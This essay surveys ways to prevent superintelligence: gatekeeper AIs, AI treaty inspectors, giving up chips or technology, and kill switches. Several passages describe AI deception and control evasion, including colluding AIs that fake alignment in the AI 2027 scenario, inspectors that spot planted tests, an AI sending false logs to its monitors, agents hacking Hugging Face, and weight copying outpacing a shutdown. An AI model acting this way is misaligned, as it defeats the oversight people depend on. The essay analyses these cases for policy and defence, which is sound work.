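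The gatekeeper could also change what people want. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a machine that is supposed to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, and might do so by altering people's brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. Tegmark's gatekeeper uses a milder method, spreading the view that people are better off without superintelligence. If the campaign succeeds, hardly anyone feels restricted, but that is little evidence that the restriction is right.

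The gatekeeper also needs rules for cyborgs. A person with a memory implant is clearly not a superintelligence, but one who thinks mostly with the help of a data centre may be. The rules must cover every case in between, as well as people who are already past the limit when the gatekeeper finds them.

Mathematical proof could help with some of these instructions. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, describes research that aims to build programs and prove that they have certain properties, such as that a human can shut them down. This works for short programs and simple properties, and AI that writes proofs could extend it to much more complex ones. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can write one for a program that halts when someone presses a button, but nobody has one for "as little as possible" that covers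 the hospital case.

Goertzel admits that specifying the goals is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". The nanny would be open to thoughtful people telling it that it was misinterpreting its goals, though he grants that it might also misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded. He would want experience with it before giving it much power. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to fix it. He thinks the plan should be judged against the alternatives, which is fair, but one of them is a treaty, which governments can amend if it turns out to have a flaw.

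### How a gatekeeper could lead to lock-in

A permanent gatekeeper would be a clear case of lock-in. *What is lock-in?* attributes to the physicist Riedel a definition under which values are locked in once a single AGI authority stands above everyone else and its values don't change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an authority could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

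An AI authority could store whole digital minds that understand its goals in detail and consult them about new cases, whereas written laws leave later generations to guess what the lawmakers would have thought. Digital error correction would repair random damage to the data, and copies in different places would protect it from disasters. If the authority kept its goals at ten sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and rebuilt lost sites by the end of the year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

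**Stable goals.** An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals. To prevent this, the authority could regularly reset its systems to a tested original and let fresh copies decide difficult cases by majority vote. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong in about one case in 100,000. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so voting protects against random changes but not against errors the designers made at the beginning, which every copy inherits. A very cautious authority could also forbid technological progress, or even philosophy, that might lead it to reconsider.

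Many regimes have fallen to foreign armies, or because their own soldiers and police stopped obeying. A world authority has no foreign enemies, and one that runs on AI doesn't need human soldiers or police. The AI's immortality may matter less. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

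They also consider an extreme case in which a human-level AI watches each person full time, though they think far less surveillance would probably be enough. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight AI chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, surveillance would cost about $88,000 a year for each person, or $730 trillion for today's world population, which is roughly six times world GDP. If prices fell a hundredfold, it would cost about 6% of GDP.

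They are most confident about lock-in lasting millions of years on Earth, since an authority that doesn't mind stagnation has few reasons to change. They are less sure that an AI's goals could stay the same while it learned, and they claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his case for the importance of this century. The idea is speculative, but a gatekeeper could do lasting harm in far less than a million years, for example by enforcing a badly chosen rule for two hundred years.

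A gatekeeper designed to lock in only one rule, and leave people free to change everything else, would probably end up imposing other restrictions too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant authority might have to prevent weapons of mass destruction, rival institutions of similar strength and unauthorised settlement of space in order to stay dominant. A gatekeeper would have reasons to prevent all three. For example, it might confine people to the Solar System, even if they had the technology to leave, because a distant colony could build a superintelligence out of its reach.

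An expiry date or a way to amend the rules would make lock-in less severe. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as a democratic vote. A gatekeeper designed this way seems much better than a permanent one, though it would have to count the votes honestly and not manipulate the voters.

Goertzel's 200-year limit is cruder. If people learn to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they have to wait another 180, which he thinks is tolerable because the nanny will keep them alive and comfortable. If they still haven't learned after 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again. But the nanny is programmed to hand over control to a more intelligent AI by the deadline, whether or not anyone has made such an AI safe. The handover would be better tied to evidence of safety than to a date.

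### Who would set its goals

Whoever writes the gatekeeper's goals decides what the rest of humanity may do. Goertzel describes two ways to install such an AI. One group could do it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could do it together by cooperating more closely than they do now. The first would be a global coup, even if the group meant well. The second would require an agreement at least as hard to reach as an inspection treaty, because governments would give up control permanently or for centuries, whereas they could later end inspections.

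The developers could also secretly program the AI to obey only them. Goertzel thinks they would have a reason not to, because anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. This is a weak safeguard, since a developer who already commanded the world's robots would have little to fear from kidnappers. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is more convincing because outsiders could look for hidden instructions. But publishing the design of a mildly superhuman AI would also help anyone who wanted to build one without the restrictions.

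Turchin's route is the most worrying. An intelligence service that conquered the world would probably do so for national or sectarian reasons, and prevent superintelligence mainly to protect its own power. He notes that corrupt officials could use the system for private profit, and that centralised systems often fail to monitor their own centre. The AI police might therefore not watch the laboratory that built it. Turchin and colleagues add that the idea of using the first powerful AI to take over the world gives governments a motive to turn AI into a weapon. Proposing a gatekeeper could therefore intensify the AI race that the gatekeeper is supposed to end.

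### AI as a treaty inspector

Governments could start using an AI inspector soon, because it requires neither a conquest nor a superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, illustrates the separate question of how much governments should rely on one.

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the United States and China each depend on a superintelligence that secretly pursues its own goals. The two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries would replace them with a single successor, Consensus-1, programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The old AIs design it and its hardware together, so that each side can verify the other's work. Under international monitoring, both countries then replace the old AIs with Consensus-1 on all their chips. But the old AIs have made their own bargain with each other, and Consensus-1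 serves them. It waits until robots run most of the economy, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

The other ending has a more ordinary dispute, over whether the leading Chinese AI is aligned. American diplomats suspect that it is only pretending to be, and offer a set of tests, designed by their own AI, for China to run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and the leading AI passes. The Americans then ask how long that AI has been in charge of the data centres' security, and the talks make no progress. Later the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the future.

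The story shows how a treaty could fail even though both governments kept their promises and checked each other's work, because the people doing the checking relied on AIs they could not check. A story can't show that any of this will happen. Using two inspectors from rival countries protects well against national bias, but the safeguard is weak if the inspectors have more in common with each other than with the people they work for.

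The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Anthropic's audits, larger models misbehaved less, but the largest was also the most aware of being tested. AI agents also hacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran. This record is good enough for a tool that flags suspicious files for people, but far from good enough for a system that controls the world's robots.

Awareness of testing is a particular problem for an inspector, because the obvious way to check one is to plant fake violations. If an inspector really missed 3% of violations, the chance that it would find all of 100 planted ones would be

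0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A perfect score on planted violations would be fairly strong evidence that the gatekeeper misses less than 3% of real ones, but only if it can't tell the two apart. A gatekeeper that can tell them apart might report every planted violation and ignore a real one by an AI it favoured.

Several precautions would help. The United States and China could each use an inspector it had trained separately, and human experts could recheck a random sample of the files that neither inspector had flagged. The inspectors could be older, weaker models, which are less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, though they might also miss more. Copies of an inspector should not be able to communicate with one another. In *AI 2027*, researchers expose a deceptive AI by questioning isolated copies of it, which contradict one another because they can't coordinate their answers. Finnveden and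 colleagues recommend similar methods for real systems, including thousands of separate conversations with copies of the same AI.

An inspector with these safeguards could make a treaty much cheaper to enforce, and less intrusive because fewer people would see a company's secrets. The treaty's members would still have to decide what to do about a government that refused to act on the inspector's reports.

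## Giving up the technology

A ban on AI training must be enforced because the chips and knowledge needed to break it still exist. Governments could also try to get rid of them. The most drastic way is to return to a society without advanced technology. A much smaller step is to scrap AI chips and close the factories that make them.

### From Butler to Tegmark

The earliest proposal to avoid the danger from AI by giving up technology may be a letter by Samuel Butler, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. Butler was a young English sheep farmer who had recently read Darwin, and a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter on 13 June 1863. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, that people were already becoming their servants, and that machines would eventually rule. He called for "war to the death" against them. If people couldn't do without machines,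 he argued, they were already slaves.

Butler imagines the outcome in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a remote country behind high mountains, a professor convinces people that machines will overtake them. A civil war between machinists and anti-machinists kills half the population, and the winners destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They choose that number after years of arguing over whether to ban a mangle popular with washerwomen, which the cut-off narrowly does. Butler is satirizing a real problem, since any cut-off date bans harmless machines along with dangerous ones. The Erewhonians are also poorly prepared to deal with outsiders, and by the end the narrator is looking for investors to help ship them to Queensland as plantation workers.

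In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without the large facilities and rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He called for relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His proposal is much closer to MIRI's research ban than to Butler's war on machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted a narrower "fine-grained relinquishment" that would ban dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continued.

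Tegmark's reversion scenario is similar in scale to Butler's. An AI kills everyone who knows any science and leaves about 100 million people living as medieval farmers. Tegmark describes this as a possible future and doesn't recommend it.

### Stopping all invention, or one line of it

Bostrom defines technology broadly, to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people as well as machines. Stopping its development completely would mean coming close to ending invention worldwide. He considers this hardly realistic, and thinks that success would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". A permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved counts as an existential catastrophe in this sense, even if nobody dies.

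Halting technological progress seems worse the more one values achievements that may be thousands of years away. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could find a world stuck at today's technology quite tolerable, and far better than extinction. Returning to earlier technology is much harder to defend on those grounds, because it would also take away what people already have.

Giving up one dangerous line of research can sacrifice little. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it could also let countries produce bomb material in smaller plants with less energy, so he would discourage the research. More generally, he would slow down technologies that add to the danger and speed up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can help even if people eventually invent everything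 that can be invented, because the defence may then arrive before the weapon. It helps much less when no good defence is possible, and many supporters of a ban fear that this is the case with superintelligence.

Safe work is also harder to separate from dangerous work in AI than in uranium enrichment. Countries that gave up biological weapons could keep making vaccines, but Sotala and Yampolskiy see no clear line between safe and dangerous research on AGI. They conclude that nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like it, and they reject relinquishment as unworkable. But in 2014, when they wrote, researchers could train leading AI systems on a handful of chips. Frontier systems now need thousands, so there is a large stock of hardware that governments could remove.

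### Did Japan give up the gun?

The most famous case of a society giving up a powerful technology is Japan's supposed return to the sword. Japanese armies adopted matchlock guns in the mid-sixteenth century and soon used them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese turned away from firearms after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years, until Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The environmentalist Bill McKibben later cited Japan in arguing that people should stop AGI research.

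Historians of Japan have largely rejected Perrin's account. Enomoto's article *Giving Up the Gun* (2018), which borrows the title of Perrin's book, collects their evidence that all classes kept guns. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Even after a major uprising in 1637–38, a new lord gave surviving rebels back the 324 guns his predecessor had confiscated. Japan probably had between 150,000 and 200,000 guns, which farmers used mostly to hunt or to scare animals away from their crops.

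The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, restricted gunmaking, and production fell steeply. But with the wars over, few people needed new guns anyway. In the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy quotes the historian Peter Lorge's verdict that the gunpowder revolution was "rendered irrelevant by peace". This weakens the case for Japan as a model for giving up AI, because governments and companies are still interested in AI.

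The Japanese did control how people used their guns. Villages kept track of the guns and decided who could have one, and Enomoto describes a man who lost his permission because the village thought him selfish. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also informally agreed not to shoot at each other. These controls resemble MIRI's treaty, which lets people keep AI chips for approved uses, more than they resemble relinquishment.

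Perrin's story is closest to the truth about gunmaking, where progress slowed to a crawl. The slowdown was safe because the shoguns had closed the country to most foreigners and faced no serious enemy. After Perry's visit, Japan's lords hurried to buy modern weapons, and by 1905 the country had defeated Russia in a war. Perrin also thought the long peace proved that an economy can stop growing and still prosper. The historian Watt (1979), who reviewed the book in *a giant step back*, could not see how the peace proved this.

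### How the Amish choose

Conn compares Tegmark's scenario to the Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America. They are a better example than Japan of people who refuse useful technology, but they haven't gone back to a pre-industrial life. They judge each technology separately, mainly by how it would affect their families and community.

Each Amish church district, usually of 20 to 40 families, has its own rules, which its members reaffirm twice a year. Most districts let members ride in cars but not own them, because owning cars would let members live and work far apart. Many keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a nearby shed. They generally refuse electricity from the public grid but may accept batteries, diesel generators or solar panels. Sometimes a few members try a new device while the others watch how it affects them, and the district may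 later tell them to give it up.

This method has worked well for the Amish for over a century. Their population doubles about every 20 years, and most children raised in the community choose to join the church as adults. It is a good way to decide whether a technology is worth having, but a poor way to prevent superintelligence, because an Amish district that refuses a machine doesn't stop its neighbours from building it.

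The Amish also depend on those neighbours. They go to modern hospitals and buy engines, tools and medicines from factories they would never run. If everyone lived like the Amish, nobody would make the engines or the medicines. The Amish are pacifists and have no army, and the American state protects them from anyone who would take their land. In 1972 its Supreme Court ruled that they could take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

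### Lost skills in Tasmania

A society might also lose technology without deciding to. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants used a much smaller range of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago.

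In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to keep its skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, by an amount *α* on average, but they vary by an amount *β*, so someone occasionally does better. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by about

*β*(0.577 + ln *N*) − *α*.

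A larger population has more chances to produce an exceptional learner, so it can keep harder skills. Maintaining a skill takes about 230 people if *α* is six times *β*, and about 4,500 if it is nine times *β*. The second figure is slightly more than most estimates of Tasmania's population.

The model may not explain what happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend mainly on their climate and how they get their food, and that simple tools were adequate for the Tasmanians' needs. They may have stopped fishing because seals and other foods gave them more fat for less work. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and found little support for the idea that population size explains how complex a society's tools are.

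Even if Henrich is right, Tasmania gives little reason to expect that the world would forget how to build computers on its own. The loss there took thousands of years, in a tiny population that had no writing. In Henrich's model, the 100 million survivors of Tegmark's scenario could keep skills with an *α* up to 19 times *β*, about twice the limit for 4,000 people. That may be why the AI in Tegmark's scenario has to kill everyone who knows any science.

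Tasmania's isolation ended when British settlers arrived in 1803. Within about thirty years they had killed or removed nearly all the Aboriginal people on the island, though descendants live there today. Bostrom counts the European inventions that made such conquests possible as a "black-ball event" for the people conquered, who were destroyed by technologies they hadn't invented.

None of these societies shows that people can do without a powerful technology while nearby rivals are free to use it against them. The sea protected Japan and Tasmania, and the United States protects the Amish. A worldwide reversion would avoid this problem because there would be no outsiders to fear. It would still have to deal with its own members, starting with the effects of the reversion on them.

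### What a full reversion would cost

The largest cost is food. Factories turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and estimates suggest that the crops grown with it feed about 48% of the world's population. For 8.3 billion people that is

0.48 × 8.3 × 10⁹ ≈ 4 billion.

Many of the others would also starve without tractors, pumps, refrigeration and long-distance transport. The world had about 1 billion people in 1800, and perhaps 200 million in the early Middle Ages, whose farming Tegmark's survivors copy.

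| | Today | Before industry |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.3 billion | About 1 billion in 1800 |
| People who depend on synthetic fertiliser | About 4 billion | None |
| Children who die before 15 | About 4% | Nearly half |
| Deaths under 15 each year | Under 6 million | About 17 million |

The last figure for the pre-industrial world assumes 1 billion people and 35 births a year per thousand, or 35 million births a year. If 48% of those children died, the deaths would come to about 17 million a year, roughly three times today's number in a population an eighth the size. Over the thousand years that Tegmark expects reversion to last, 17 billion children would die, twice the number of people now alive.

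A reverted society could improve on this by remembering to boil drinking water, wash hands before surgery and vaccinate against smallpox, none of which needs electricity. But people who know why these things work already know a good deal of science. The more knowledge a society keeps to save its children, the easier it is for someone to start rebuilding the technology it gave up.

Natural disasters would also kill more people. The Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed far fewer there in 2007, about 3,400, largely because satellites and radio had given people time to reach shelters. Asteroids are a smaller worry. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite models in which one large enough to threaten civilisation arrives every 500,000 years or more, though some models allow for one every 100,000. Even at the higher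 rate, the chance over a thousand years is only about 1%. In 2022 NASA showed that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit, but people would lose that ability if they gave up the technology.

As a rough comparison based on these numbers, a sudden reversion that killed 4 billion people would be worse for people alive now than superintelligence, unless superintelligence had more than a 48% chance of causing extinction. If the population fell to 1 billion, the break-even point would be 88%. Counting future generations changes the answer, because only a reversion would leave survivors who could have descendants. But those descendants would live much harder lives, with the stagnation Bostrom describes as their best case.

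A slow reversion could avoid the mass starvation. If couples had one child on average, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the population would fall to about 1 billion in roughly a century. During that century people would still need modern farming and medicine, so they would need some other way to prevent superintelligence. If that worked for a hundred years, there seems to be little reason for them to give up modern technology afterwards.

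### Would it last?

In Bostrom's story of the bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, society gives up some of its technology. After several cities are destroyed, governments ban glass, seize batteries and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In a worse version, society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb even from scrap. But the survivors remember how the bomb works and pass that knowledge on, so the danger returns once their descendants relearn how to make glass and generate electricity. If the knowledge is lost, Bostrom expects people to rediscover it when they take up nuclear physics again.

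The same would apply to AI, though a computer chip is much harder to make than a sheet of glass. Survivors would have libraries, ruins full of refined metal, and the knowledge that computers are possible. Japan had a victorious modern navy 52 years after Perry's visit. It could buy ships and hire foreign engineers, so a world that had reverted to older technology would take longer to rebuild. But if the books survived, it probably wouldn't take the millennium that Tegmark expects.

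Someone would probably try. Suppose the world consists of 1,000 separate communities, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of starting to rebuild industry. The chance that none has begun after 50 years is

0.9999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Giving up the technology would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if each community's chance of returning to it were no more than about 1 in 1.4 million per year. No religion or government has ever made people follow its rules that reliably.

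A community that rebuilt industry would also be very hard to stop. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed around 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. The defeated army was larger and had rifles, so farmers with spears would do even worse. Once one community had this advantage, its neighbours would have to copy it or submit, which would give even people who wanted a simple life a reason to industrialise.

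If an enforcer kept its aircraft, satellites and computers while everyone else farmed, someone within it could still build a superintelligence, and the farmers would have no way to check. Tegmark's AI avoids this problem by destroying itself and its robots, but then nobody is left to stop people from redeveloping the technology.

### Removing AI chips and the factories that make them

Governments could make superintelligence much harder to build without giving up most modern technology. They could remove AI chips, which the world managed without until recently. The programmer Anthony Berglas once proposed destroying powerful processors and making new ones slower, but later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed this could prevent AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen was more hopeful, because chip factories are few, expensive and very hard to hide.

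MIRI's draft treaty would keep the chips under monitoring, mainly so that people can go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit that this leaves a short breakout time, which would give other governments little time to react. If China had 5 million H100-equivalents and left the treaty, those chips could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours at 40% of their peak speed. If governments instead decommissioned both the chips and their supply chain, Scher and colleagues think a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure.

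They don't show how they arrive at that figure, but it is plausible. A factory for advanced chips takes several years to build even when all the equipment is for sale. ASML needed roughly two decades to turn its most advanced printing method, extreme ultraviolet lithography, into a commercial machine. A country starting again would benefit from knowing that the method works, but it would have to recreate thousands of specialised suppliers.

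Some of the necessary knowledge would also disappear, perhaps within a few idle years. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified nuclear warhead material, in 1989. When it needed more around 2000, most of the experts had left and the records were incomplete, so engineers took years to make the material properly again. Chipmaking depends at least as heavily on experience that nobody has written down. Whatever happened in Tasmania, the sensible lesson from Henrich's model is that a difficult skill can vanish when the small group that practises it breaks up.

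**What else depends on these chips?** Scrapping only the AI chips would end most chatbots, machine translation and AI analysis of medical scans. It would also set back scientific computing, since many supercomputers use the same hardware. But the factories could make replacements within months, so a decade's delay would require closing them too. That would do far more harm, because they also make the processors in smartphones, laptops and the servers that banks and telephone networks use. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip, for example by its large high-bandwidth memory. A ban on making AI chips could therefore spare the other products, but the country would still have factories that it could switch back to making AI chips.

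| What governments remove | What people lose | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Most AI services and some scientific computing | Months |
| AI chips and all advanced chip factories | Also new smartphones, fast laptops and modern servers | A decade or more, by MIRI's estimate |
| All advanced technology | Also most of the world's food and medicine | Generations, if the knowledge survives |

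**Which older hardware could stay?** MIRI's draft treaty counts a chip as advanced if its maker used a 28-nanometre process or a newer one. (Smaller numbers generally mean newer and faster chips.) The draft uses this line to control exports to countries outside the treaty, not to decide what to scrap, but it would be a reasonable place to start. Google made its first AI chip on a 28-nanometre process in 2015. That chip couldn't train models, but it could run them, doing 8-bit arithmetic about a twentieth as fast as an H100. The lithography machines that print 28-nanometre chips can also make much better ones, and Chinese manufacturers have used them to make 7-nanometre chips.

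A safer limit would therefore be around 65 nanometres, the technology of about 2007. Many chips in cars, household appliances and industrial machinery already use technology this old, or could. People would still have email, websites and mobile phones (the first iPhone had a 90-nanometre processor), though video and large online services would get worse.

Training AI on such hardware would be possible but very conspicuous. A top graphics card of 2008, made on a 65-nanometre process, performed about 0.93 × 10¹² operations a second and drew 236 watts. At 40% of peak speed, it would take about a million of these cards, drawing 240 megawatts, to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, compared with 965 H100s drawing about one megawatt. A new AI chip made on the old process would be more efficient than the 2008 card, so inspectors would still have to check what the remaining factories were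 making.

The chips would be the cheapest part to give up. At 2025 prices, 50 million H100-equivalents would cost about $1.6 trillion, or 1.3% of one year's world GDP. Governments wouldn't have to destroy them. If the chips last about five years, halting production would remove nearly all of them in that time. MIRI's draft includes a milder measure, a possible cap on yearly production, and Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if inspectors couldn't prevent smuggling. Closing the advanced factories would be much more expensive. During the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned because they couldn't get enough parts, many of them cheap, older chips.

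Removing the technology would make some inspections simpler. If AI chips were illegal, inspectors would only have to find them, not tell whether they were being used for training or inference. Removal would also help with home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor. If no factories made replacements, fast home computers would gradually wear out, perhaps before better training methods made them dangerous.

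Hidden chips are the weak point. If inspectors missed 0.1% of the world's stock, the owner of those 50,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and there would be no decade of warning. Cheating would also bring a bigger advantage than it does under monitoring. A government that still has its chips could put them back to work within hours of discovering a violation, but one that had scrapped them would have to wait years while its rival moved ahead. Governments would therefore be wise to finish searching for hidden chips before destroying the declared ones. Until then they could keep the declared chips switched off under seal, losing the AI services but keeping the ability to respond to a violation.

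## Emergency shutdown if prevention fails

A kill switch is a prepared means of quickly stopping AI systems or AI development. If a ban fails, it could work against a dangerous AI that is being trained or run in a data centre the authorities know about. But nobody has a good plan for stopping an AI that has already copied itself to computers around the world.

### What a kill switch would switch off

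AI has no single equivalent of the emergency shutdown systems that halt an entire refinery or chemical plant when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that people could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and block one network address or many. Different companies control each of these measures. Before officials can give a useful order, they need to know where the AI is running, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

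Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, rank the options for an emergency shutdown in the United States, with the least precise and most costly last.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch for trouble | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody looks carefully |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
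| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| 5. Order other companies to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one connection |
| 6. Cut the electricity | The power company or government | The site has backup power, or the AI runs abroad |

In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted version. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off the electricity. The officials would probably have to go to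 court. If the power were cut, the data centre might switch to its own generators, as data centres did in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection.

Even a short delay matters, because an AI can copy itself quickly. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending a copy takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits a second = 800 seconds,

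or about 13 minutes. In a day on backup power, the AI could send more than 100 copies. Each would just fit in the memory of 13 H100s, fewer than the 16 that MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep unsupervised. The authorities should therefore disconnect the network before they cut the power. Data centres could also limit outgoing traffic in advance. At 10 megabits a second, one copy would take over nine days.

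### What AI companies have prepared

OpenAI changed its emergency procedures after its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. The staff have to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company wants to eventually make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. That seems wise, since 30 minutes is long enough to send two copies of the model in the example above.

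A fast shutdown can't help against an attack that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage. In a report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, it described giving a monitor ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 of them every time and never caught 20. METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Testers designed these attacks to be hard to spot, so the results may exaggerate the problem.

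Salesforce, a business software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. A customer can use it to stop anything from a single request to all the agents on its account. The switch should work well against a malfunctioning agent, but less well against one that has secretly created other accounts.

### What governments have proposed

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 23 July 2026, as Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after:

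- an AI sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- an AI does something its makers did not intend that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage;
- an AI hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor;
- an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. Disobeying would cost up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to disobey for a while.

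The bill has bigger problems than the size of its fine. It covers only AI that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% of peak speed. Many of this year's Claude models may have needed less for their training runs, though regulators might also count earlier experiments, and the secretary could change the definition every year. The bill does not cover incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test, so lawyers could argue about whether an AI that has broken out of a test is still being tested. The bill also doesn't provide for stopping a training run, which is the power a ban on superintelligence would most need.

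California may go further. In September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving a kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Under the resulting recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. Such a cap would do more to prevent superintelligence than anything in the federal bill. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. As of 23 November, none of the three main California and federal proposals was law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

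The British government has refused to create such a power. After members of the House of Lords called for one, the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for a country with few of the world's AI chips, but much weaker for the United States, which has most of them. In October the British government proposed a different power, to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

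Officials with the right powers might still hesitate to use them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Shutting down AI over a false alarm will also do more harm as more hospitals and banks depend on it. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* suggests requiring companies to keep a weaker, safer model ready, much as hospitals keep backup generators. If customers lost only some quality for a few days, officials could act on much weaker evidence.

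### An AI that has already spread

Kill switches of this kind are useless once an AI is running on thousands of unidentified computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States might in theory take on its own, quickly and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes that the AI is an imminent threat to the US government and to people in general, and that it may be able to survive without human maintenance. In *How to kill a rogue AI* (Vox, 2026), he said that people suggest "wild options" without considering whether they would work or whether they would cause as many problems as they solve.

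**Nuclear electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its peak the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. A 1-centimetre antenna would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

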